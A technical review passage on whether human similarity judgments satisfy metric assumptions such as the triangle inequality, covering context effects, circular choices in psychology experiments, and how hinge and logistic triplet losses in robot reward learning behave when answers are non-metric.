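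| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 1/2 | r = 1/2, no final power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to K | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| A to M | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A to C, direct | 2.83 | 4 | 8 | 2.83 |
| A to C through K | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.83 |
| A to C through M | 2.83 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

M is closer to A than K is under straight-line distance, and the two are equally close under city-block distance. K is closer, as the coincidence hypothesis requires, only when r is below 1. But when r = 1/2, the route through K is half as long as the direct distance, so the triangle inequality fails.

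The last two columns rank the pairs identically, but in the last one the triangle inequality holds and segmental additivity fails, because the straight route through M is longer than the direct distance. Rankings can't show which of the two assumptions is wrong. Tversky and Gati therefore conclude that separable attributes can't satisfy both at once. One can still keep the metric by giving up additivity.

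An embedding can also fit these judgments, because training does not have to put M on the line between A and C. It could place A, K, C and the fourth combination, a short plant with broad leaves, at the corners of a square, and M far enough above the plane that it is farther from each corner than neighbouring corners are from each other. All these distances would then be in the order that people give, but the embedding would need three dimensions for objects that vary in only two ways.

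The effect also depends on what people compare. Sanborn and colleagues point out that no single value of r explains both the violations for objects that are easy to tell apart and the good fit of the straight-line distance for objects that people confuse. Many pairs of attributes fall between separable and integral. A mug's height above the table and its distance from a laptop look separable, since a person can easily judge one and ignore the other. If they are, a trajectory that matches a second one exactly in height and a third exactly in laptop distance may seem close to both, even though the second and third seem far apart.

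### From ratings to distances

Ratings contain more information than rankings, but to test the inequality with them a researcher must decide how similarity translates into distance. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, used the law of generalization that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987, by which similarity falls exponentially with distance:

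sim(A, B) = exp(−d(A, B))

Identical items have a similarity of 1, and the similarity of very distant items approaches 0. Starting from the triangle inequality, d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C), reverse the signs and take the exponential of both sides. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the result is

sim(A, C) ≥ sim(A, B) · sim(B, C)

If Jamaica's similarity to Cuba is 0.8 and Cuba's to Russia is 0.7, then Jamaica's similarity to Russia must be at least 0.56.

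Yearsley and colleagues tested this multiplicative rule with 19 triplets of countries and 21 triplets of other things, such as razor, knife and fork. They chose triplets in which they expected two pairs to be similar and the third dissimilar, because only such triplets are likely to break the rule. Participants recruited online each saw one of the two lists and rated every pair in it from 1 to 9, with both items on the screen. The researchers excluded people whose ratings varied too little or too much, which left 388 of 431. They then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

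Some violations will occur by chance. About 25% of the 729 possible combinations of three ratings break the rule, and Yearsley and colleagues took this as the chance rate. For each triplet, they tested whether the proportion of people who broke the rule was significantly higher than this. 4 of the 19 country triplets and 10 of the 21 others passed the test. About one in 20 would pass by chance. Tversky's own example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia was among the four, with 41.4% of people breaking the rule. The highest rate was 59.4%, for razor, knife and fork.

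A violation is impossible if either of the pairs expected to be similar is rated 1, because the product is then zero. When Yearsley and colleagues excluded these responses, the chance rate rose to 33%. The number of triplets above chance rose to 14 for the general items but fell to 3 for the countries, which was no longer significantly more than expected by chance.

Yearsley and colleagues consider the 25% rate conservative because it allows for many errors by people who obey the rule, but it isn't conservative for every triplet. If someone's real similarities lie exactly on the boundary, small errors will push the ratings over it about half the time. Only two triplets had violation rates above 50%, the one with the razor and another made up of feather, fur and bear.

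The rescaling also matters because it turns a rating of 1 into a similarity of zero, which corresponds to an infinite distance under Shepard's law. Someone who rates the two similar pairs 2 and the third pair 1 therefore counts as violating the triangle inequality, even though the ratings differ by only one point.

The choice of law matters even more. Some psychologists use a Gaussian law instead, in which similarity is exp(−d²). The lower limit on the third similarity then becomes

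sim(A, C) ≥ sim(A, B) · sim(B, C) · exp(−2 · d(A, B) · d(B, C))

The extra factor is less than 1 whenever neither distance is zero, so under the Gaussian law some ratings that break the multiplicative rule are still consistent with a metric. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, the limit drops from 0.56 to 0.32. Yearsley and colleagues defend the exponential law for their experiment, arguing that the Gaussian one applies to items that people easily confuse and have practised identifying at length. Their items were easy to tell apart, and people rated each pair only once.

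They ran the experiment partly to test a quantum model of similarity, related to the one that Epping and colleagues fitted to colours. In its simplest form, items are lines through a common point, and the similarity of two items depends on the squared cosine of the angle between their lines. Suppose lines A and B are 30 degrees apart, B and C are 30 degrees apart, and A and C are 60 degrees apart. The squared cosines are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. The last is less than the product of the first two, 0.56, so the similarities break the multiplicative rule. The model therefore predicts the violations, but it still contains a metric, because angles between lines always obey the triangle inequality.

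A proposal by Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008) weakens the limit much further. It starts from similarities that follow Shepard's law and treats them as inner products in a Hilbert space, a vector space that can have infinitely many dimensions. A function that gives inner products of this kind is called a kernel. If every item has a similarity of 1 to itself, the distance between two items is

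d(A, B) = √(2 − 2 · sim(A, B))

Yearsley and colleagues count this among the models that can violate the triangle inequality. Distances calculated from the similarities with Shepard's exponential formula can violate it, but the kernel distance can't, because it is an ordinary straight-line distance in the larger space. The kernel distance does not satisfy segmental additivity, however. For three points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with similarity exp(−|x − y|), the kernel distance is 1.12 for each step and 1.32 from end to end, much less than the sum of the two steps.

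For each conversion, the table gives the lowest similarity A and C can have without violating the triangle inequality when the other two similarities are 0.8 and 0.7.

| How similarity depends on distance | Lowest similarity of A and C |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.56 |
| Gaussian | 0.32 |
| Squared cosine of an angle | 0.25 |
| Kernel distance | 0.01 |

A rating equivalent to 0.3 would violate the triangle inequality under the first two conversions and satisfy it under the others. The experiment is good evidence that people's ratings of some sets of items don't fit a metric combined with Shepard's law, but weaker evidence against metrics in general.

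### How common are violations?

All the triplets in that experiment were chosen to provoke violations, yet the average violation rate was 23% for the countries, slightly below chance, and 31% for the other items. Yearsley and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say it offers no guidance about randomly chosen triplets.

A few ambiguous items may cause many of the violations. In *Inducing Metric Violations in Human Similarity Judgements* (2006), Laub, Macke and colleagues analysed three people's similarity ratings of 20 photographs of faces. Sixteen of the faces were clearly male or female. Earlier viewers had called three others male about half the time, and the last was an average of many faces. Each person rated all 190 pairs four times on a scale from 1 to 5.

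For each participant, Laub and colleagues selected unambiguous faces whose dissimilarities fitted straight-line distances almost perfectly. Adding a single ambiguous face broke the fit. They suggest that such a face makes people switch between ways of seeing it, which changes how much each feature counts.

Dissimilarity ratings can satisfy the triangle inequality and still not fit straight-line distances. Suppose that one face is at distance 1 from three others, which are all at distance 2 from one another. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality because no detour is shorter than the direct route. But the first face would have to be halfway between every pair of the others, which is impossible in a flat space with any number of dimensions. Laub and colleagues found several violations of the triangle inequality in the ratings of the first person, whose results they describe in most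 detail. But they had selected the original faces for their good fit, so adding almost any face might have made the fit worse. Adding an unambiguous face for comparison would have shown how much the ambiguity contributed.

There is little data on items that weren't selected to test the triangle inequality. In *Networks of Emotion Concepts*, Toivonen, Kivelä and colleagues (2012) had 20 people rate the similarity of all 1,225 pairs of 50 emotion words, on a scale from 0 to 5. The words were among those that Finnish speakers most often produce. The researchers looked for triplets in which two pairs had average ratings of at least 3 and the third pair's rating was at most half of either. Sixteen of the 19,600 possible triplets qualified. In one of them, love was very similar to both missing and forgiving, but missing and forgiving had little in common.

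Toivonen and colleagues make clear that this is not a count of violations, because whether a triplet violates the inequality depends on how ratings are converted to distances. To map the words, they treated identity as a rating of 6 and used d = 1 − s/6, where s is the average rating. A triplet with ratings of 3, 3 and 1.5 only just meets their criteria, but this conversion gives distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, which comfortably satisfy the inequality. If s/6 is instead a similarity that follows Shepard's law, the same triplet lies exactly on the boundary, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

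There were few lopsided triplets partly because a clear violation needs two very similar pairs, and only about 2% of the pairs had an average rating of 3.5 or more. Averaging over 20 people may also hide violations by individuals.

Yearsley and colleagues cite only one published violation rate, and it is far lower than their own. In a 2011 study of what makes an item typical of its category, Voorspoels and colleagues found violations in at most 0.13% of cases. But they calculated similarities from lists of features instead of asking people to rate pairs, and direct ratings might behave differently. Violations do occur in human ratings, at least under Shepard's law and for items chosen to produce them, but their frequency among ordinary items is not well known.

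## How does context change what people judge similar?

Psychologists call it a context effect when the similarity of two items depends on what else a person is looking at or thinking about. The context may be the other items in the question, the items the person saw earlier, or the purpose and wording of the task. Context effects can make answers about which pair is more similar circular, and only circular answers can rule out every metric. Reward learning can't easily avoid effects from other items in the question, because pick-two and anchored queries always show three behaviours at once.

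### Austria, Sweden and a third country

In Tversky's best-known demonstration of a context effect, people chose the country most similar to Austria. Some chose among Sweden, Hungary and Poland, and others among Sweden, Hungary and Norway. The table shows their choices, based on figures from *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993).

| | Poland as third option | Norway as third option |
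|---|---|---|
| Chose Sweden | 49% | 14% |
| Chose Hungary | 36% | 60% |
| Chose the third option | 15% | 26% |

People choose Sweden over Hungary as the country more similar to Austria when Poland is also on the list, but they choose Hungary over Sweden when Norway replaces Poland. Tversky explained this by the diagnosticity principle, which holds that features gain weight in similarity judgments when they help people sort the items in front of them into groups. When a separate group of people sorted the countries, they tended to put Austria with Sweden and Poland with Hungary, which at the time separated democracies from communist states. With Norway in Poland's place, they tended to put Sweden with Norway and Austria with Hungary, a division by geography. Austria and Sweden therefore seemed more similar when politics was the natural way to sort the list.

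Substitution could also explain the difference. Suppose some people always find Austria most similar to the Nordic countries. They all choose Sweden when Poland is the third option, but divide between Sweden and Norway when Norway is available, so Sweden's share falls even though nobody's similarity judgments have changed. If everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, Sweden's share in the group offered Norway would have been 40%, and the difference between the groups would shrink from 35 percentage points to 9. This probably overcorrects, since some of those people might have chosen Hungary.

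Evers and Lakens (2014) separated the two explanations in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*. They adapted Tversky's originals into four studies, two with drawings of faces and two with 20 sets of countries. The studies had 855 participants in total. Each participant first chose the most similar option, as in the original experiments, and then ranked all three. An extra option can take choices away from Sweden, but it can't change whether a person ranks Sweden above Hungary unless it changes how similar they seem to the target country.

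The choices shifted in Tversky's direction by 4.75% on average, much less than in his experiments. In the rankings, the shift was −2.9 percentage points for Dutch students judging faces and −1.2 for Dutch students judging countries, compared with 17.5 for American online workers judging faces and 1.2 for Americans judging countries. A combined analysis of the rankings found no reliable effect.

The 17.5-point shift is too large to ignore, and Evers and Lakens can't explain it. They suggest that it may be a false positive, or that diagnosticity may affect visible features, such as the shape of a mouth, but not features people have to recall, such as a country's politics. An earlier ranking experiment by Medin and Kroll found a small effect with geometric shapes. Participants ranked the option that Tversky's principle favours higher in 55% of trials, against 50% by chance. Trajectories on a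 screen are more like shapes and faces than countries, so the null results for countries offer only limited reassurance.

In two experiments, Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997, *Similarity in context*) asked 150 students which of three figures was most similar to a standard. Two options were about equally good, and the third was so poor that students chose it less than 1% of the time, which left little room for substitution. The third option had a small influence on their choices, but not the one that Tversky's principle predicts.

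In some trials, the poor option shared a feature with one good option and the standard, such as the same eyes. People chose that good option about two percentage points less often than the other. In other trials, the poor option and one good option shared a feature that the standard lacked. The principle predicts that people would group this good option with the poor one and so choose it less often, but they chose it about one point more often. Goldstone and colleagues infer that people give more weight to features that vary more among the options. If three faces have three different mouths but only two kinds of eyes, the mouth gets more weight.

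### When a worse option helps its neighbour

Adding an option can also make people choose a similar one more often, which researchers call the attraction effect. In *Context effects in similarity judgments*, Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues argue that this effect counteracts the diagnosticity effect and may explain why diagnosticity is hard to replicate.

In their first experiment, 210 online participants chose which of three spirals was most similar to a target spiral 7 cm across. The sizes came in steps of 10%. Two options were always the same number of steps from the target, one larger and one smaller. For example, options four steps away are 10.2 cm and 4.8 cm across. The third option, the distractor, could be any number of steps larger or smaller than the target. When the distractor was two to four steps from the target, participants chose the option on the distractor's side of the target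 less often than the one on the other side. When the distractor was six to eight steps away, and so clearly a worse match than the option on its side, they chose that option more often.

Diagnosticity and substitution both predict the first result, and the experiment can't distinguish between them because participants chose one option instead of ranking all three. The second result is better evidence of a context effect, because substitution can only take choices away from an option's neighbour and so can't explain why a poor distractor puts the neighbour ahead.

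A second experiment with 210 people and lines of different lengths gave the same pattern when the distractor was longer than the target, but not when it was shorter. However, people in this experiment also tended to judge shorter lines as more similar to the target, so the two main options weren't equally good to begin with.

Yearsley and colleagues propose a model in which context either helps or hinders a comparison. Leaving out the effect of the other main option, the similarity of an option A to a target T when a distractor C is present is

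s(A, T; C) = s(A, T) + α · s(C, A) · s(A, T) − β · s(A, C) · s(C, T)

where α and β are weights fitted to the data. The term with α represents thinking of C, then A, then T, which helps the comparison. The term with β represents thinking of A, then C, then T, which interrupts it. Suppose that both weights are 0.5, A's similarity to T is 0.6 and its similarity to C is 0.9. If C's similarity to T is 0.7, making it a better match than A, A's score falls to 0.56. If C's similarity to T is only 0.4, A's score rises to 0.69. An equally good option on the other side, which hardly resembles C, stays close to 0.6, so A falls behind it in the first case and moves ahead in the second.

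The model fitted both experiments much better than a version without context. That is evidence for context effects, but it doesn't show that these two trains of thought cause them, or that attraction caused the weak results for countries and faces. Unlike the spirals and lines, which differ in only one way, countries and faces differ in many.

### Circular choices

The studies of diagnosticity and attraction compare how often groups of people choose an option when the list of options changes. Goldstone and colleagues looked for circular choices by the same person, which would conflict more directly with a fixed similarity. Each question offered only two options, so substitution couldn't affect the choices.

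Fifty-eight students saw a target wedge above two other wedges and chose which of the two was more similar to the target. The wedges varied in angle, size and hue. The table shows how many steps each of three options was from the target on each dimension.

| | Angle | Size | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A is two steps closer to the target than B in angle, but B is one step closer in both size and hue. Likewise, B is two steps closer than C in size, and C is two steps closer than A in hue. In every pair, one item therefore has a two-step advantage on one dimension, while the other has a one-step advantage on each of the remaining two.

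A student who cared mostly about hue would always prefer C, then B, then A, and so would never give circular answers. To prevent this, the computer used the first 144 of each student's 288 trials to balance the dimensions. After each choice, it made the chosen wedge slightly less similar to the target and the rejected one slightly more similar. Goldstone and colleagues analysed only the remaining 144 trials.

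Students chose the option with the single large advantage 61% of the time, although the three options were about equally popular overall. Twenty-five of the 58 students judged the target more similar to A than to B, to B than to C, and to C than to A, in each case more than half the time. Another eight gave circular answers in the opposite direction. Together, these two groups made up 57% of the students, compared with the 25% expected if everyone had answered at random.

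Students with a consistent order of preference could also produce some circular patterns by mistake. If so, the three patterns that differ from the main one in a single comparison should also be common, but only 14 students showed any of them. When Goldstone and colleagues tested each student separately, 22 of the 58 departed reliably from every consistent order.

No fixed similarity function can produce these choices. If s(T, X) is the similarity of the target T to an option X, they require

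s(T, A) > s(T, B), s(T, B) > s(T, C) and s(T, C) > s(T, A)

and therefore s(T, A) > s(T, A), which is impossible.

The argument doesn't assume symmetry, because T is in the same position every time. Neither a bias for each item nor the contrast model with fixed weights and saliences can fit these judgments. An asymmetric function could fit the earlier circle of three bird photographs, where the query changes, but here the function has to change with the options.

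This can happen if, for example, people square each difference between the two options before adding up the advantages. A's two-step advantage over B is then worth 4, and B's two one-step advantages are together worth 2, so A wins. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A. Without the squaring, every comparison would be a tie. The rule fits Goldstone and colleagues' explanation that people rely most on the dimension that best distinguishes the two options.

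Pick-two queries could produce the same contradiction. This would happen if a person picked T and A from T, A and B, then T and B from T, B and C, then T and C from T, C and A. A triplet loss cannot fit all three answers, so it can only trade off errors among them.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary items. Goldstone and colleagues found no circular choices in pilot tests without the balancing step. In another study, people saw two pairs of revolving shapes and chose the pair whose members were more similar. Only 4% of triplets were intransitive (circular), compared with about a quarter expected from random answers. The two figures measure different things, since one counts people and the other counts sets of comparisons. But both studies are consistent with circular choices being rare unless the options are nearly tied and have different strengths.

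### Features that people overlook

Context can affect a comparison even when only two items are on the screen. In another experiment by Goldstone and colleagues, 98 students rated the similarity of figures by moving a cursor along a line with 550 positions. In one set, A and B were curves of the same thickness but different orientations. C was identical to B except slightly thicker, so C ought to be less similar to A than B is.

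Half the students saw both pairs on the same screen. Across nine sets of figures built in this way, they gave A and B an average rating of 274, and A and C 224. The other students saw only one pair at a time, and their averages were 265 and 259, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People seem not to consider line thickness until they see it vary, so when A and B appear alone, their matching thickness doesn't raise their rating. For control figures that differed in more obvious ways, the gap between the two pairs' ratings was about the same in both conditions.

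Context also changes how similar people judge words to be. Medin and colleagues asked 63 students to rate similarity from 1 to 9. When students saw one pair at a time, they rated sunrise less similar to sunset (4.6) than to sunbeam (5.2). When they saw all three words together, they rated sunrise more similar to sunset (6.4) than to sunbeam (5.7). Medin and colleagues suggest that people who see only a pair of opposites focus on the one way they differ, and that a third word draws attention to what the opposites have in common. Across eight such sets, showing all three words together raised the average rating for opposites from 4.5 to 5.5, and for the other pairs only from 5.0 to 5.3. However, the pair rated more similar changed in only two of the eight sets.

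### Items seen earlier

Ratings also depend on the items people saw in earlier questions. Goldstone and colleagues cite a 1972 study by Sjöberg, in which people rated falcon and chicken as more similar when the set of items, mostly birds, included a wasp instead of a sparrow, since any two birds look alike next to a wasp. The psychologist Allen Parducci theorized that people also spread their ratings over the whole scale, so the same pair can get a high rating among dissimilar pairs and a low one among similar pairs.

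Tversky found a related effect. People rated pairs of countries as more similar when they saw both European pairs and South American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. He thought that being European becomes worth noticing only when some of the countries are not. Medin and colleagues report that the effect remains after controlling for people's tendency to give the same average rating to any set of pairs.

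Many of these effects would do little harm to ordinal data. If including a wasp raises the ratings of all pairs of birds by the same amount, the most similar pair stays the most similar. The same is true if "European" adds an equal amount to the rating of every European pair.

However, earlier experience can also change which features people use, and so change how they rank things by similarity. Medin and colleagues describe a study of infants aged 10 to 12 months, who at first generalized from one cup to others by overall similarity. After they learned that a bottom helps a cup hold things, they generalized by whether a container had a bottom. In another study, novices grouped physics problems by surface features, while experts grouped them by the principles needed to solve them. Similarly, someone who has watched a robot drop a mug might start comparing trajectories by height.

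### Purpose and wording

Naming a purpose can considerably change how similar people judge two things to be. In a 1982 study by Barsalou, people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar when the researcher mentioned pets than when the researcher gave no context. Even a single noun can change which features people use to compare objects. Three-year-olds rely more on shape, and less on size or texture, when an experimenter shows them an object and says "See this wug? Can you find another wug?" than when the experimenter asks only for "another one".

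Asking people about difference instead of similarity does not always reverse the order of their answers. It nearly did in some of Tversky's data, where the correlation between the two kinds of judgment was −0.98. But Medin and colleagues found correlations of only −0.67 and −0.70 in two sets of figures designed to separate them. With some of these figures, people asked which option was more similar to the standard tended to choose the same one as people asked which was more different.

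Goldstone and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were told which properties to compare still considered other properties. Stating a purpose in the question may therefore reduce the influence of context without removing it.

### Is similarity empty without a respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman saw this flexibility as a reason to give up on similarity, which he called "a pretender, an imposter, a quack" in 1972. Any two things have endlessly many properties in common and differ in endlessly many others. A mug and a laptop both weigh less than a piano, less than two pianos, and so on. Goodman argued that calling two things similar is therefore uninformative unless one says in what respect. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, her listeners may have no idea what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players, and once she has added that, she no longer needs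 the word "similar".

This objection applies directly to a question like "which two of these trajectories are most similar?", which doesn't specify in what respect to compare them. Medin and colleagues reply that the comparison itself determines the respects. In their view, people look for ways to line up the two items, and a property of one suggests what to look for in the other. They don't start with a complete list of each item's properties and then count the matches.

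To test this, they drew ambiguous figures, one of which could have either three or four prongs depending on whether a bump counted as a prong. Twenty-four students listed the similarities and differences between each ambiguous figure and a partner figure. Half of the students saw the pronged figure with a partner that clearly had three prongs, and the other half saw it with one that clearly had four. On average, 15.8 of the 24 students described an ambiguous figure in a way that matched its partner, and 4.9 described it in the opposite way. Most descriptions matched the partner even when students were listing differences. For example, a student who saw the four-pronged partner might write that one of the ambiguous figure's four prongs was warped.

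Medin and colleagues also argue that Goodman overlooks how people combine respects. Knowing that two snakes have the same colour doesn't reveal much about whether both are dangerous, but if they are alike in many ways, what is true of one is more likely to be true of the other. A judgment of overall similarity combines several properties, and naming a single respect doesn't explain how people combine them.

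The respects vary in an orderly way, which is a good reply to the charge that similarity is arbitrary but is less helpful for predicting which respects people will use. Medin and colleagues don't offer a mathematical model that covers all their results, and some of those results surprised them. They expected metaphorical pairs, such as skin and bark, to seem less similar when shown alongside a more ordinary partner, such as hair. Instead, the average rating for metaphorical pairs hardly changed, and the rating for ordinary pairs rose from 5.0 to 5.8.

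The reply also weakens Bobu and colleagues' case for asking about similarity without specifying a task. If the comparison itself determines the respects in which people judge similarity, then without a task those respects depend on which trajectories are in the query. When three trajectories differ greatly in height and only slightly in their distance from the laptop, people may ignore the laptop, even if that small difference matters to the reward.

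### Context effects in trained models

Context effects in people's similarity judgments could carry over to a model trained on those judgments. Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues tested this with computer vision models in *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, presented at the Vision Sciences Society's meeting in May 2026. They collected similarity ratings of medical pathology images and household objects, varying the context of the rating task to induce context effects. They then trained models on the ratings and compared how well the models captured human similarity and generalized to new examples.

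Model performance differed widely between the context conditions. Daggett and colleagues warn that performance alone may not be a good measure of whether a model represents images as people do. For instance, a model could predict ratings from its own condition very well because that context made people rely on one obvious feature, and then fail when another feature matters.

Their abstract doesn't give the size of the differences or describe the contexts, so we can't use the result to estimate how much worse a reward model would be. Because the data were ratings, the contexts may have mainly changed how people used the scale, as the wasp may have done for the falcon and the chicken. Asking which pair is more similar would remove much of the problem in that case, but not if the contexts changed which features people compared.

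## What does a triplet loss do with non-metric answers?

A triplet loss can train an embedding on any set of answers, whether or not a distance could have produced them. Each term depends only on the margin and the difference between two distances. The loss never adds distances, so no part of it corresponds to the triangle inequality, which the squared distance in *SIRL* violates anyway. When human similarity violates the inequality, the lowest possible loss rises only if no arrangement of points can reproduce the order in the answers. Even with a low loss, the embedding can be badly distorted.

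### A broken triangle that fits

Each pair gives a trajectory's height above the table and its distance from the laptop: A = (0, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). Suppose a person compares two trajectories by whichever feature matches best, so their dissimilarity is the smaller of the differences in height and distance.

| Pair | Person's dissimilarity | Squared distance between the points |
|---|---|---|
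| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 |

The person's dissimilarities break the triangle inequality, because 1 is more than 0 + 0. The person finds B more similar to A than C is, and B more similar to C than A is. The points already fit both answers, and with a margin of 0.5, each answer has a loss of max(1 − 2 + 0.5, 0) = 0. Someone who judged by straight-line distance would give the same answers.

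A fourth trajectory, M = (0.5, 0.5), makes the fit harder. It matches none of the others exactly, so its dissimilarity to each is 0.5, and the person ranks B, M, C from most to least similar to A. But M's squared distance from A is only 0.5, which puts it ahead of B. Training can correct this by adding a third coordinate and moving M one unit along it. The squared distances from A are then 1 to B, 1.5 to M and 2 to C, and the loss is zero again. However, the new coordinate adds no information about the robot's movement beyond what the first two already measure.

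A repair of this kind always exists if the answers contain no cycles, because for any ranking of the pairs, Guttman's theorem guarantees a map that reproduces it. The triplet loss is a hinge loss, so it falls in a straight line and stays at zero beyond the margin. *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019) points out that bringing such a loss to zero is equivalent to finding points that satisfy every answer. With enough dimensions, even severe violations of the triangle inequality therefore need not keep the loss above zero.

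### An item that attracts every answer

Unlike a pick-two query, an anchored query can record an asymmetry. But *VICE* (2022), which presents a method for learning embeddings from odd-one-out choices, suggests that the anchor may affect which features people use, whereas a question without an anchor makes them consider all three pairs.

The simplest asymmetry is a bias towards salient items. Suppose the anchor X is at a squared distance, as used in *SIRL*, of 1.0 from an ordinary item B and 1.2 from a salient item Q. The person's bias subtracts 0.5 from Q's distance, so they pick Q because 0.7 is less than 1.0. The triplet loss has no bias term, so it treats Q as the closer item. With a margin of 0.5, the loss is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 0.7, and training lowers it by pulling Q towards X and pushing B away.

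The same thing happens at every anchor. Suppose three ordinary items sit at the corners of a triangle, with a squared distance of 1.0 between each pair, and Q sits above the centre, at a squared distance of 1.2 from each corner. Q is the outlier, but the person picks Q over another corner whichever corner is the anchor. If the corners stay where they are, the loss for these answers reaches zero only when Q's squared distance to each of them has fallen to 0.5, which makes Q each corner's nearest neighbour.

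Hubs are items that are close to many others. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), a study of how word embeddings represent descriptions of piano performances, notes that hubs distort similarity structure, especially in spaces with many dimensions. Such spaces can produce hubs without any human bias, so a hub doesn't prove that people find the item salient. Correcting hubs afterwards isn't reliable. In that study, a standard correction made the shortest neighbour lists match musicians' judgments less well.

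The loss doesn't reveal the distortion. Item biases can't make the answers circular, because they cancel around any circle of comparisons, so a map with enough dimensions fits the answers perfectly. One such map gives each ordinary item its own coordinate, which is √0.5 for that item and zero for every other item, and gives Q no such coordinate. This adds 1.0 to the squared distance between two ordinary items but only 0.5 to the squared distance between Q and an ordinary item. The distances from X become 2.0 to B and 1.7 to Q, which matches the order the person reported. A map with few dimensions can't include these extra coordinates, so training has to move Q instead.

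A fitted bias term makes this unnecessary. The loss for an answer that prefers Q to B becomes

max( [d(X, Q) − b(Q)] − [d(X, B) − b(B)] + α, 0 )

where b is an item's bias, and training adjusts the biases together with φ. With b(Q) = 0.5 and b(B) = 0, the original distances give the right answer. The loss is still 0.2, because the gap of 0.3 is smaller than the margin, but multiplying all the distances and biases by 5/3 brings it to zero. Q remains an outlier on the map, and the reward can use φ without the biases.

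The bias term lets the model learn the right map but doesn't guarantee that it will. Raising Q's bias by 0.5 has exactly the same effect on anchored answers as subtracting 0.5 from Q's distance to every other item. Only the limited number of dimensions distinguishes the two, because Q can't easily move closer to everything at once on a map with many items and few dimensions. A trajectory that nobody has judged also has no fitted bias, unless a network learns to predict one.

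### Split answers

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. Bobu and colleagues let users rotate their view of the robot, and some users judged similarity differently depending on the viewpoint. Let p be the share of answers that say P is closer to the anchor X than N is, and let g be the gap d(X, N) − d(X, P), which is positive when the map agrees with them. The average triplet loss is

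L(g) = p · max(α − g, 0) + (1 − p) · max(α + g, 0)

When g is between −α and α, neither maximum is cut off at zero, and the formula simplifies to

L(g) = α − (2p − 1) · g

If p is more than one half, the loss falls until the gap g reaches the margin α. Beyond that, the first term stays at zero while the second keeps growing, so the loss rises again unless p is 1. Any majority, however small, therefore makes the full margin the best gap. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the loss is 0.5 at a gap of zero and 0.4 at a gap of 0.5. If the answers split evenly with the same margin, every gap between −0.5 and 0.5 is equally good.

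A logistic loss replaces the straight lines with smooth curves:

L(g) = p · ln(1 + exp(−g)) + (1 − p) · ln(1 + exp(g))

This is the penalty that follows from the Bradley-Terry formula when each option's score is minus its distance from the anchor. According to *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* (2019), using it on triplets is equivalent to an existing method called stochastic triplet embedding. Its slope is

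[(1 − p) · exp(g) − p] / [1 + exp(g)]

which is zero when exp(g) = p/(1 − p). The best gap is therefore ln(p/(1 − p)), or ln 1.5 = 0.41 for p = 0.6.

| Share who say P is closer | Best gap, hinge loss with margin 0.5 | Best gap, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 4.60 |

*Boosting Algorithms* (2008) notes that the underlying probability can't be recovered from the output that minimizes the hinge loss. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) finds that, of the several losses it compares, only the hinge loss solves the classification problem directly, without also estimating probabilities. The hinge loss is therefore enough for a designer who wants only to predict the majority's answer. But a reward built on the embedding takes the positions of the points as its input, and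 a 51% majority moves them as far apart as a 90% majority would.

The size of the majority matters when questions place conflicting demands on the same points. When the gap between a question's two distances is inside the margin, the average gradient of the hinge loss with respect to that gap has magnitude 2p − 1, where p is the majority's share of the answers. This is 0.2 for a 60% majority and 0.8 for a 90% one. If one network can't satisfy both, it usually fits the larger majority.

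Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016) give the logistic loss a firmer statistical basis in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*. They assume that the items are points in d dimensions and that a known formula, such as the logistic one, turns each gap into the probability of an answer. The answers then determine every gap. Adding the same constant to all the squared distances leaves every gap unchanged, so the gaps alone don't determine the distances. But with more than d + 2 points, only one constant is compatible with d dimensions, so the whole map can be recovered. The number of answers needed for n items grows roughly as d · n · log n.

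All of this assumes that people's answers reflect a distance. Suppose 60% of people watch from the side and all say P is closer, while the other 40% watch from above and all say N is. The logistic loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, the same gap as for a crowd of people who can hardly decide. That gap doesn't describe anyone's judgment from either viewpoint. The logistic loss also needs a limit on the size of the map, because a question that has a unanimous answer, or was answered only once, would on its own push the gap toward infinity. Jain and colleagues impose such a limit.

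### Answers in a circle

Suppose that a person finds A more similar to T than B is, B more similar than C, and C more similar than A, as many of the students who judged wedges did. Let a, b and c be the squared distances from T to the three options. A triplet term is never less than the expression inside its maximum, so the total loss is at least

(a − b + α) + (b − c + α) + (c − a + α) = 3α

The distances cancel, so the total loss is at least 3α for any embedding. With a margin α of 0.5, the three answers give a loss of at least 1.5, or 0.5 each. A useless map that puts every behaviour at the same point also has a loss of 0.5 per answer, so training on these answers alone doesn't favour any other map over it. Pick-two queries add three terms with A, B or C as the anchor. Those terms can fall to zero, but the total loss still can't go below 3α.

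The logistic loss also has a floor. The three gaps must add up to zero, and because the loss curve bends upwards, the total loss is lowest when all three are zero. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.693, per answer, the same as when a model gives both possible answers equal probability. For each loss, the floor per answer is the same for longer circles.

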